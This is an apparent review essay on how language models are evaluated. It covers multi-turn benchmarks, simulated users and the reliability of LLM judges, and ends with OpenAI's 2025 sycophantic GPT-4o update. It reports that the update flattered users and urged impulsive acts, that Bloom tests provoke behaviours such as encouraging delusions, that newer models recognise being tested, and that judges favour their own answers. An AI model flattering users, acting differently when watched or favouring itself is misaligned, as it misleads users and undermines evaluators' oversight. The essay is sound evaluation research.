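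They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies were causing the trouble. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points because large gains and large losses offset each other. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most with tool calls and lowered scores on code, presumably because the earlier drafts were useful there. Some answers would have changed on any rerun, but in a check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the edited versions scored about 36 points higher than reruns with the original history. Those conversations had gone badly, so the typical effect is much smaller.

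Two other studies found that a conversation can shrink or erase a strong model's lead. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' medical questions and follow-ups, graded by an LLM judge. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, while GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. Follow-up questions may be harder, which would explain why every model declined but not why some declined so much more than others. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested questions that require combining several facts. Llama 3.3 70B led a Gemma model by 5.1 points when each question came in one message, but the two were about level when it was split across several messages.

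Training seems to reduce this weakness. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer a split-up request as they would answer the complete one, and the models reached 92 to 100% of their single-turn performance. Their single-turn ability stayed roughly the same, so a developer comparing checkpoints from such a run would see most of the improvement only in a conversation test.

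### How well judges grade a conversation

Most of the results above come from tasks that a program can score. For advice or editing, a person or a model has to read the transcript. In 2023 *TencentLLMEval* found GPT-4 weak on dialogues that need long memory. A judge with this weakness could miss that the ninth reply contradicts the second message. Newer models can read much longer texts, but asking the judge an easier question has improved grading the most.

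*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 conversation histories of up to ten turns, each ending with a user message. The tested model writes only the next reply. In one history, a man looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy. Later he asks for dessert recipes for her without mentioning the allergy again. Other histories test whether the model still follows an instruction from the first message, edits the right version of a document, or sticks to a correct earlier statement when the user contradicts it.

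For each history, a person wrote a yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the final reply alone. In the dessert example, the question is whether any of the recipes contains nuts. The table shows how often a judge agreed with experienced human raters when given such a question, and when given only the full conversation and general criteria.

| Skill tested | Full conversation | Item-specific question |
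|---|---|---|
| Keeping to an instruction | 44% | 92% |
| Remembering facts about the user | 38% | 95% |
| Editing the right version | 32% | 95% |
| Staying consistent | 31% | 94% |
| Overall | 37% | 94% |

The judge agreed with human raters on only 37% of pass-or-fail verdicts overall, which is worse than tossing a coin. The raters passed only about 23% of the replies, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. Since the judge disagreed with them on 63% of replies, it must have passed at least half of those they failed. It probably missed the same details as the models it was grading. Correcting the 94% agreement for chance gives a kappa of about 0.83, which is still very high.

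People now put their effort into writing the test instead of grading replies. Trained raters spent about 74 minutes on each item, even starting from a machine-written draft, or roughly 335 hours for the whole benchmark. They also have to anticipate the failure when they write the question, since a judge that only checks desserts for nuts will pass a recipe that leaves out the oven temperature. The researchers excluded items whose question was too hard for a current judge, so the 94% applies only to conversations already selected for being easy to grade.

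Broader qualities are harder to reduce to one question. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) had three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rate replies to messages from 1,000 people seeking support. Each message had ten replies, one from a human and nine from models, and the raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

The judges gave higher scores than the experts did. Their scores were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and sometimes unreliable on safety and relevance. Inflated scores don't change a ranking if the judge adds the same amount to every model, but they matter if a developer requires an average safety score of, say, 4 before release. The researchers averaged each model's scores over all the conversations before comparing judges with experts. Good agreement therefore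 shows that a judge ranks models much as experts do, but the judge may still be wrong about a particular reply. The conversations were single exchanges, so the study doesn't test whether judges can follow a long session.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether simulated users rank models as people do. The researchers paid 107 people to hold 909 conversations with nine models, getting help with a mathematics problem or writing a document, and to rate the model afterwards. They then had GPT-4o play the user in the same tasks and a GPT-4o judge rate the results.

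A basic simulated user wrote much longer messages than real people did, averaging 90 words in the mathematics sessions compared with 16. It was also more polite and explained its reasoning in full. The researchers improved it with a profile of each real user, including their message length, how often they asked for clarification, and what they already knew. They grouped the conversations by model and by difficulty or document type, then calculated the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings across the 27 groups.

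| Who talked to the model | Who rated it | Mathematics | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user | GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Simulated user with a profile | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Basic simulated user | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The first row includes only the judge's errors, and the other two also include the simulated user's. A basic simulated user damaged the ranking considerably more than the judge did, and adding profiles recovered much of the loss. However, the researchers drew each profile from the conversation whose rating they were trying to match, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new users.

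Even a correlation of 0.70 may overstate how well the method separates good models. People rated most of the models about equally at helping with documents, apart from two weak Phi-3 models. Any judge that gave those two low scores would have a higher correlation. Dou and colleagues' best simulated user rated 18 models on the same kind of task and gave 17 of them between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10. Real users were not a very consistent standard either, since two people who worked on the same mathematics problem with the same model gave ratings more than one point apart 56% of the time. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $6.50 for a real one, so an evaluator can afford many more of them.

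Two studies on tau-bench looked more closely at what simulated users do differently. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

People in four countries then played the customer in 18 retail tasks. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real customers. In a sample of 45 failed conversations of each kind, the agent caused 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with real ones. Real customers more often misunderstood the task or left out part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would learn little about helping confused customers.

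The agent averaged 50% success on these tasks with simulated customers and 45.2% with real American users. That overall gap is small, but the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation therefore gave a good estimate only for the first group. The researchers also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks, where real users succeeded 31% of the time and simulated ones never did. Part of that gap is probably selection bias, because the researchers labelled a task hardest if it failed in all five simulated runs, and some of those tasks would have succeeded in a sixth.

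Zhou and colleagues ran all 165 tau-bench tasks with 451 real people and compared the results with those from 31 simulated users. The simulated users gave complete information at the start, rarely showed frustration, and changed approach instead of complaining when the agent made a mistake. This made the test easier than it was with real people. The simulated users also rated the agent too generously. More capable models weren't consistently better at playing a user, so replacing the simulator with the newest model may not help.

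Both tau-bench studies used a single agent, so they can't show whether a different user would have changed how agents rank. The ranking stays the same if an easy customer raises every agent's score equally. But it could change if some agents are better at drawing information out of vague customers, because that skill doesn't help when the customer volunteers everything.

Simulated users can distort tests of flattery, which depend on how the user reacts to being contradicted or agreed with. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulated user pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, and reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken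 view, this simulator disputed the endorsement 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. A flattering model would therefore receive corrections in the test that real users would seldom give. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude behaved much more like real users in this respect, so evaluators need to check the simulator they use.

An LLM judge is a poor way to make that check. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge gave simulated users a higher average quality score than the reference dialogues, 0.851 against 0.772. The paper attributes this partly to longer conversations and partly to the simulated users' cooperative, wordy style, which makes them unlike people.

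### Bloom: measuring one behaviour over many conversations

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool from Anthropic that automates the whole process. It measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. The evaluator describes the behaviour and can add example transcripts. One model then works out what to look for, invents scenarios, and plays the user and any software tools in each conversation. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

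That share is useful mainly for comparing models that have faced the same kind of pressure from a simulated user. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would meet the behaviour, because the simulated user tries to bring it out and adapts to the model's replies, and the conversation can stop as soon as the behaviour appears.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Its correlation may also be somewhat inflated, since Opus was the best of 11 and the researchers had refined the judging instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, as they acknowledge. Opus and the human labels agreed best at the two ends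 of the scale, which matters most for a pass mark of 7.

In a second check, the researchers instructed Claude models to show ten unusual behaviours, such as flattery or growing more cheerful as the conversation went on, and hid those instructions from the judge. Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the altered model for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

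The results depend heavily on which model plays the user. The increasingly cheerful model scored about 6 points above the ordinary one when Opus 4.1 played the user, but only about 1 point above it when GPT-5 did. Rankings can also change with the set-up. Researchers ranked four Claude models by how much each favoured itself when choosing between options. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.63 across different conversation lengths but only 0.38 across different amounts of reasoning by the evaluating model. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every set-up, but the order of the other three changed considerably.

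Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a proof is right, because the judge may not be able to tell. They also warn that newer Claude models often recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would with real users.

### Fixed prompts and free conversations

With a fixed prompt, every model receives the same input, so a difference between two answers comes from the models or from chance. An evaluator can change one word and see how the answer changes, or compare two answers side by side. Bloom's ordinary mode can't guarantee this control, but the tool has a separate option for single-turn tests with identical prompts. Free conversations also take longer to read, and two of them may have little in common after the first message.

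A fixed prompt can't show how a model handles the effects of its own earlier replies. The models Laban and Hayashi tested could solve the problems, and struggled only when they had guessed too early and then had to revise their answer. MT-Bench mostly misses this because its second question is fixed. Models can also do better in a longer conversation. In the Bloom test of self-favouring, the bias tended to appear less often after the first turn, because the model had a chance to take back a biased answer.

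MultiChallenge lies between the two. Its conversation histories are long enough to test memory, and every model gets the same ones. But the assistant's earlier replies come from other models, so the test shows whether a model can continue a conversation that another model began, not whether its own replies would have led to the same problems.

The way MultiChallenge was built suggests how to combine simulated users with fixed test items. A simulated user first talked to various models and tried to make them fail, and people then edited the conversations in which it succeeded into fixed test items. A developer with two checkpoints could also use a simulated user to find failures, then give both checkpoints the messages that led up to each one. The developer would need to search for failures in both checkpoints, because searching in only one would make the other look better than it is. MultiChallenge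 has a similar bias against six chosen models, because it kept only items that at least three of them had failed.

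## The 2026 audit of 21 judges

Tests of single answers and of whole conversations both often rely on an LLM judge for the score. Most studies of judges have covered only a few models, each on different data. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran 21 judges on the same three datasets in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges ranged from Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, some of the strongest models of the time. Their main claim is that the usual agreement figures greatly overstate how good judges are. The claim has some merit, but their main calculation compares two numbers that treat ties differently.

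### What the audit measured

The datasets were MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people had judged; JudgeBench, with 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer. All judges ran at temperature zero. The audit reports six measures:

- Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which the judge matches the human label, leaving out those that people called a tie.
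- Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance.
- Repeatability is how closely a judge's verdicts match over three to five runs on the same pairs, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Only 17 judges took this test.
- The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places.
- Position bias is the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%, with every pair shown in both orders.
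- Length bias is the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length.

The table shows seven of the judges.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
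| GPT-5.4-mini | 79% | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Across all 21 judges, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, and from 0.62 to 0.90 on RewardBench.

The standard software for loading RewardBench always puts the better answer first, which would have made the judges' kappas zero. With that ordering, a judge that picks the first answer 95% of the time agrees with the labels 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so even an excellent judge gets a kappa of 0. The researchers had predicted kappas no higher than 0.05 for this reason, and they randomised the order to get meaningful ones.

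### What 85% agreement is worth

According to the paper, a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, because three balanced labels (A, B and tie) make chance agreement about one third. But chance agreement of one third would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%.

The likely cause is that the raw figure leaves out ties and kappa includes them. Suppose people judge 100 comparisons and call 20 of them ties, while the judge always picks a winner. The judge matches people on 68 of the other 80. People and the judge each choose A and B equally often.

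| | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 68 of 80 (85%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 40% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The verdicts are the same in both columns. A researcher who takes agreement from the left column and kappa from the right will report a fall from 85% to 0.47 and can easily attribute all of it to chance agreement.

The RewardBench results support this explanation, because the labels contain no ties and the kappas are close to what the raw agreement implies. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 94.3% of the labels, which gives a kappa of 0.89 if chance agreement is 50%, and the audit reports 0.88. Two raters agree by chance more often when both favour the same label, which contradicts the paper's explanation for the larger gap on MT-Bench, that balanced labels raise chance agreement.

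Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest raw agreement on MT-Bench, 85.1%, and a kappa of 0.48. Correcting for chance with ties excluded would lower the 0.85 to 0.70. The remaining drop from 0.70 to 0.48, more than half of the total, seems to come from including ties.

The audit also lacks a baseline for agreement between people. In the original MT-Bench study, kappa with ties counted was about 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and about 0.45 between two people. The audit's range of 0.38 to 0.51 is therefore close to the agreement between people. The comparison is rough, because a judge can match a majority vote more easily than one person's vote, and the paper doesn't explain how it combined votes.

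Agreement without ties overstates how well judges predict human verdicts because it ignores chance agreement and drops the comparisons on which people saw no difference, which are common when two models are similar. But the audit doesn't show that judges are worse than people at this task. Its clearer finding is that MT-Bench can no longer distinguish between judges. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 span almost two years of development, yet their kappas are 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench.

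### JudgeBench: correct answers instead of preferred ones

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from hard questions whose answers a program can check: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. (The audit wrongly lists creative writing among the subjects.) They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept those it got right only some of the time. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer from these attempts. Because the same model wrote both, they are similar in style, and a judge can't succeed by recognising its own writing.

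Agreement with JudgeBench labels measures how often a judge picks the correct answer, while agreement with MT-Bench votes measures how often it picks the answer a reader preferred. An appealing answer can be wrong, like Vicuna's answer about bond purchases, which got interest rates backwards. Tan and colleagues propose that a judge consider first whether an answer does what the user asked, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. They expect crowd workers to depart from this order on hard questions, where checking an answer takes time and expertise.

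A judge trained or selected to match votes may therefore learn to share the voters' mistakes. In the audit, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th and fifth. The MT-Bench ranks are imprecise because the margin of error on each kappa is about 0.03, enough to put Llama anywhere from second to 14th. Llama's low score on JudgeBench is harder to dismiss, since it picked the correct answer in 66% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

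In 2024 GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench with a plain prompt and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and gave no credit for contradictory verdicts, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%. They nonetheless describe GPT-4o's performance as barely better than guessing. In the audit, which counted one verdict per pair, GPT-4o scored 66.7%.

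The pairs are also unusually hard for GPT-4o, since they come from questions it answered inconsistently. On a second set built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Judging ability closely followed the ability to solve the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6%, each within about two points of its score as a judge. Krumdick and colleagues had found the same dependence with finance questions.

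The audit's scores on JudgeBench may understate what current judges can do. Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but the researchers mostly switched this off to keep the judges comparable and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. In tests by Tan and colleagues on the same dataset, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% when set to reason briefly and 80.9% when set to reason at length.

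The audit did not switch off reasoning evenly across the judges. The paper's settings allow the two Gemini Pro models 128 tokens of reasoning and list no restriction for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7. On JudgeBench, MiniMax M2.7 ranked fifth and GPT-oss 120B sixth, ahead of GPT-5.4, which ranked ninth with no reasoning. The order of these models may reflect their reasoning settings more than their ability as judges.

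### Repeatable verdicts that depend on position

Two judges in the audit, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly, but many of those verdicts depended on the order of the answers.

| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
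| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge and the largest position bias. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict about as often when the answers swapped places, but its changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Over many comparisons with a random order, both judges' errors would mostly add noise. But if a developer always put the new model first, Qwen's errors would consistently help or hurt that model.

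The position bias figures seem to be twice as large as they should be. By the paper's definition, 0.192 means that one position wins about 69% of the time. If a judge picks the same answer after the order is swapped, each position gets one win. Only a changed verdict can give both wins to the same position. Qwen changed 18.9% of its verdicts, so, leaving ties aside, one position could win at most 59% of the time, for a bias of 0.095. The published values look more like the gap between the two positions' win rates. Halving them would put both judges below the paper's threshold of 0.10 for severe bias. The flip rates still support the main point, since a judge with a repeatability of 0.992 changed nearly a fifth of its verdicts when only the order differed.

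Answer position affected the weaker judges more on hard questions. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, presumably because they could usually tell which answer was right.

### The near-zero length bias

All 21 judges had a length bias below 0.011 on MT-Bench, and the researchers recommend giving it less attention in ordinary pairwise comparisons. These values are suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, so some of the 21 values should have exceeded 0.011 even if length had no effect. People also tend to choose longer answers, as the AlpacaEval data showed, so a judge that agrees with people should probably show some correlation with length.

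A simple calculation error could produce such numbers. The researchers showed the judges every pair in both orders. If the calculation reversed the verdict for the second order but not the difference in length, a preference for longer answers would raise the correlation in one order and lower it in the other, and the two effects would cancel out. Checking for this error would require the raw data, which the researchers have promised to release.

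Experiments that deliberately lengthen answers do find an effect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) added the same harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of 0.55 for the smallest Qwen 3 model and roughly 0.13 for MiniMax's models. The audit's figure for MiniMax M2.7 is 0.0004. The two scales differ, but the padding clearly affected some verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, padding also swayed three of five judges, but formatting had an even larger effect. Style bias scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly favouring headings, lists and bold text over plain prose, while position bias was at most 0.04. The audit didn't test formatting.

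### Running the same judge again

The audit's repeatability figures apply at temperature zero, and judges are much less repeatable with random sampling. *Rating Roulette* ran Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the audit's most repeatable judge, three times on MT-Bench. The model gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of comparisons, and its alpha was 0.56.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of good, closely matched answers, repeating each comparison 50 times at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the trials went against the majority verdict. More than a quarter of the questions had no dissenting verdicts, while another 28% had them in over a fifth of trials. A majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time. The order of the answers varied at random between trials, so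 some of the disagreement may be position bias, which an evaluator can remove with less computation by swapping the order.

Temperature zero doesn't make a judge fully repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on Google's cloud service. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13%. Haiku was one of the less repeatable judges in the audit, so repeatability may depend on the service that runs a model as well as on the model itself.

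Most of this noise averages out. All ten of Gemini's runs put the same models in the top three, the top five and every other such group, although neighbours in the middle of the ranking sometimes changed places. The limited number of prompts was a larger source of uncertainty. It left about half of the neighbouring models statistically tied, a problem that even a perfectly repeatable judge would have had.

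Repeated runs also do little to make a judge more accurate, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If five judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 94% of the time. Yang and colleagues found correlations above 0.94 between the errors of repeated Qwen 3 runs on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges. Going from one run to five raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. On a test of factual consistency in summaries, *Rating Roulette* found that a majority vote of three runs raised Qwen's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%.

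### Replacing the judge

Companies retire old models, so an evaluator who relies on a commercial judge will eventually have to replace it. Yang and colleagues tested whether upgrades make a judge better, using four sizes of Qwen 3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four datasets. Only two of the 18 upgrades produced a gain that remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Both were upgrades from the smallest Qwen model, which has 1.7 billion weights, to the next size up. None of the MiniMax upgrades changed pairwise accuracy by more than 2.2 points. A different judge led on each of LLMBar, a set of general pairwise comparisons, and a sample of Arena votes.

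Two judges with similar accuracy can be wrong about different answers, so they aren't interchangeable. Ayyagari had all four judges rank the same ten chat models. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18% to 29% of model pairs. Average MT-Bench scores differed by about 2 points out of 10 depending on the judge. Some of the Arena-Hard disagreement may have come from a length limit that cut off long answers.

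He also listed 15 expected results, such as a company's flagship model beating its budget model. Gemini's grades agreed with 12 of them in every run, but only eight agreed with the grades of every judge that tested them. Rerunning Gemini would therefore have given false confidence about the other four. So a developer who changes judges should save the old answers and regrade them with the new judge.

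### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4 unfairly favoured its own answers or wrote better ones. *Play Favorites* (2025) separates the two by comparing scores from nine LLM judges with expert ratings on more than 5,000 prompts and answers. If a judge's own answers are better, the experts should rate them higher too, so only the extra credit the judge gives them counts as self-preference. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently scored their own answers too high and also favoured answers from other models in the same family.

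This matters most when the comparison is between models from different companies and one of them is related to the judge. It matters less to a developer comparing two checkpoints of the same model, because the judge is about equally related to both, unless one checkpoint was trained on the judge's output. One version of Vicuna, for example, was trained on conversations that were mostly generated by GPT-4.

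### The objection from measurement theory

In a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before establishing that they work. They question the assumptions that a judge can stand in for human judgment, is a capable evaluator, can be used at scale, and is cheap.

JudgeBench gives the audit some support on human judgment, because a judge can match people's preferences without recognising correct answers. An evaluator has to decide whether preference or correctness matters before checking the judge.

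In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a judge's overall verdict its rubric explains, and found that judges depart from the rubrics they are given. They warn that a benchmark can then produce rankings that look certain but are mostly noise. Ayyagari's stable rankings don't rule this out, since a judge can apply an unstated preference the same way every time.

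Long lists of criteria seem to make this worse. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, describe a reply that told a parent melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the reply for breaking a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but flagged no violation when given the whole rulebook, which included the same rule. All the judges they tested became less consistent as the rulebook grew, almost always by becoming more lenient.

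The assumptions about scale and cost hold for the judging itself, since a judge can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon for a few dollars. But people who know the subject still have to check the judge, and they have to do so again for each new task and each new judge. Doing these checks properly takes away much of the saving, and they are easy to skip.

### The case for judges

Human raters often fail the critics' standard too. On MT-Bench, the best judges in the audit agreed with the human labels slightly more than two people agreed with each other. On a set of technical questions with graded answers, Yang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.62 between the best judge and people, compared with 0.56 between people. On another dataset, where people agreed more closely, the best judge still lagged, reaching 0.75 compared with 0.92 for a person.

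LLM judges have improved quickly on questions that have correct answers. GPT-4o struggled with JudgeBench in 2024. Eighteen months later, with little or no reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer in about 96% of the benchmark's pairs and changed about 2% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The underlying questions are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Even so, few crowd workers could do as well on university-level science and competition programming.

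LLM judges are also easier to correct than people. An evaluator can swap the order of the answers, change the instructions and rerun every comparison the same day. *Judging the Judges* tested nine ways of reducing bias, and the best raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the human labels by 11.5 points. With a similar method, the much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement, the highest of any set-up tested, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

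A good judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for crowd workers in many comparisons, but not for experts, because most of the human votes it has matched came from non-experts.

### Checking a judge before using it

Norman, Rivera and Hughes turn their findings into a five-step protocol:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
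2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, with stored responses switched off, and report its repeatability.
4. Test it on at least two datasets, one with human preferences and one with correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol is cheap to run and would catch a judge like Qwen 3 8B, but it needs additions. A judge's kappa means little unless the evaluator states whether it includes ties and reports the kappa between two human raters. Position bias matters at any level of repeatability, not just above 0.95. The protocol also doesn't test whether a judge favors padding, formatting or its own answers, or check the judge on the evaluator's own task.

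Google's guidance from October 2026, which Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, fills some of these gaps. Google advises teams to measure how much a judge's scores vary when it grades the same output several times, and to treat large swings as a sign of a vague rubric. It also advises them to compare the judge with human experts, using measures that correct for chance agreement, and to use several judges, each scoring a single criterion such as accuracy or tone, with at least two different models grading the same output.

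The melatonin example supports scoring one criterion at a time, which should also stop neat formatting from raising the score for accuracy. Correcting for chance matters because judges tend to be lenient. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore's AICET centre, found that 14 judges recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but were poor at catching invalid feedback. If 95 of 100 answers are valid, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches no errors and has a kappa of 0.

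Using several models helps less than one might expect. Models can agree because they share a mistake, although Google suggests that their agreement can reveal problems without immediate human review. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In an Amazon article, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

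An evaluator can also build a test from answers whose quality is already known. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software for this from the research organisation RAND. The software alters answers in ways that should change the correct grade, or rewords and reformats them in ways that shouldn't, and then checks whether the judge's grades change only when they should. A person reviews the altered answers before the judge grades them, because a faulty test item would make a good judge appear unreliable.

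Checks like these are especially important when failures are rare. If one message in 10,000 is harmful and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools used by millions of teachers. Only 0.6% of the flags from its 21 judges pointed to real failures. The company softened the rubrics, chose a suitable model for each judge, and raised a flag only when repeated runs all agreed. It also tested the judges on a set of invented severe failures to check that they hadn't become too lenient. The share of correct flags rose to 49%, and the judges still caught every severe failure in the set.

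## When readers and scores disagreed: GPT-4o in 2025 and expert grading in 2026

Evaluators often check automated scores by having people read the answers, and the readers sometimes disagree with the scores. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests favoured a new version of GPT-4o, but some of its own testers had doubts. OpenAI released the new version and withdrew it within days. Two studies from 2026 examined this kind of disagreement more systematically. One looked at how users try out models for themselves, and in the other a research group graded models on its own staff's work.

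### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

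OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update came to be released. The company trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

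OpenAI's automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compared it with the old version on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

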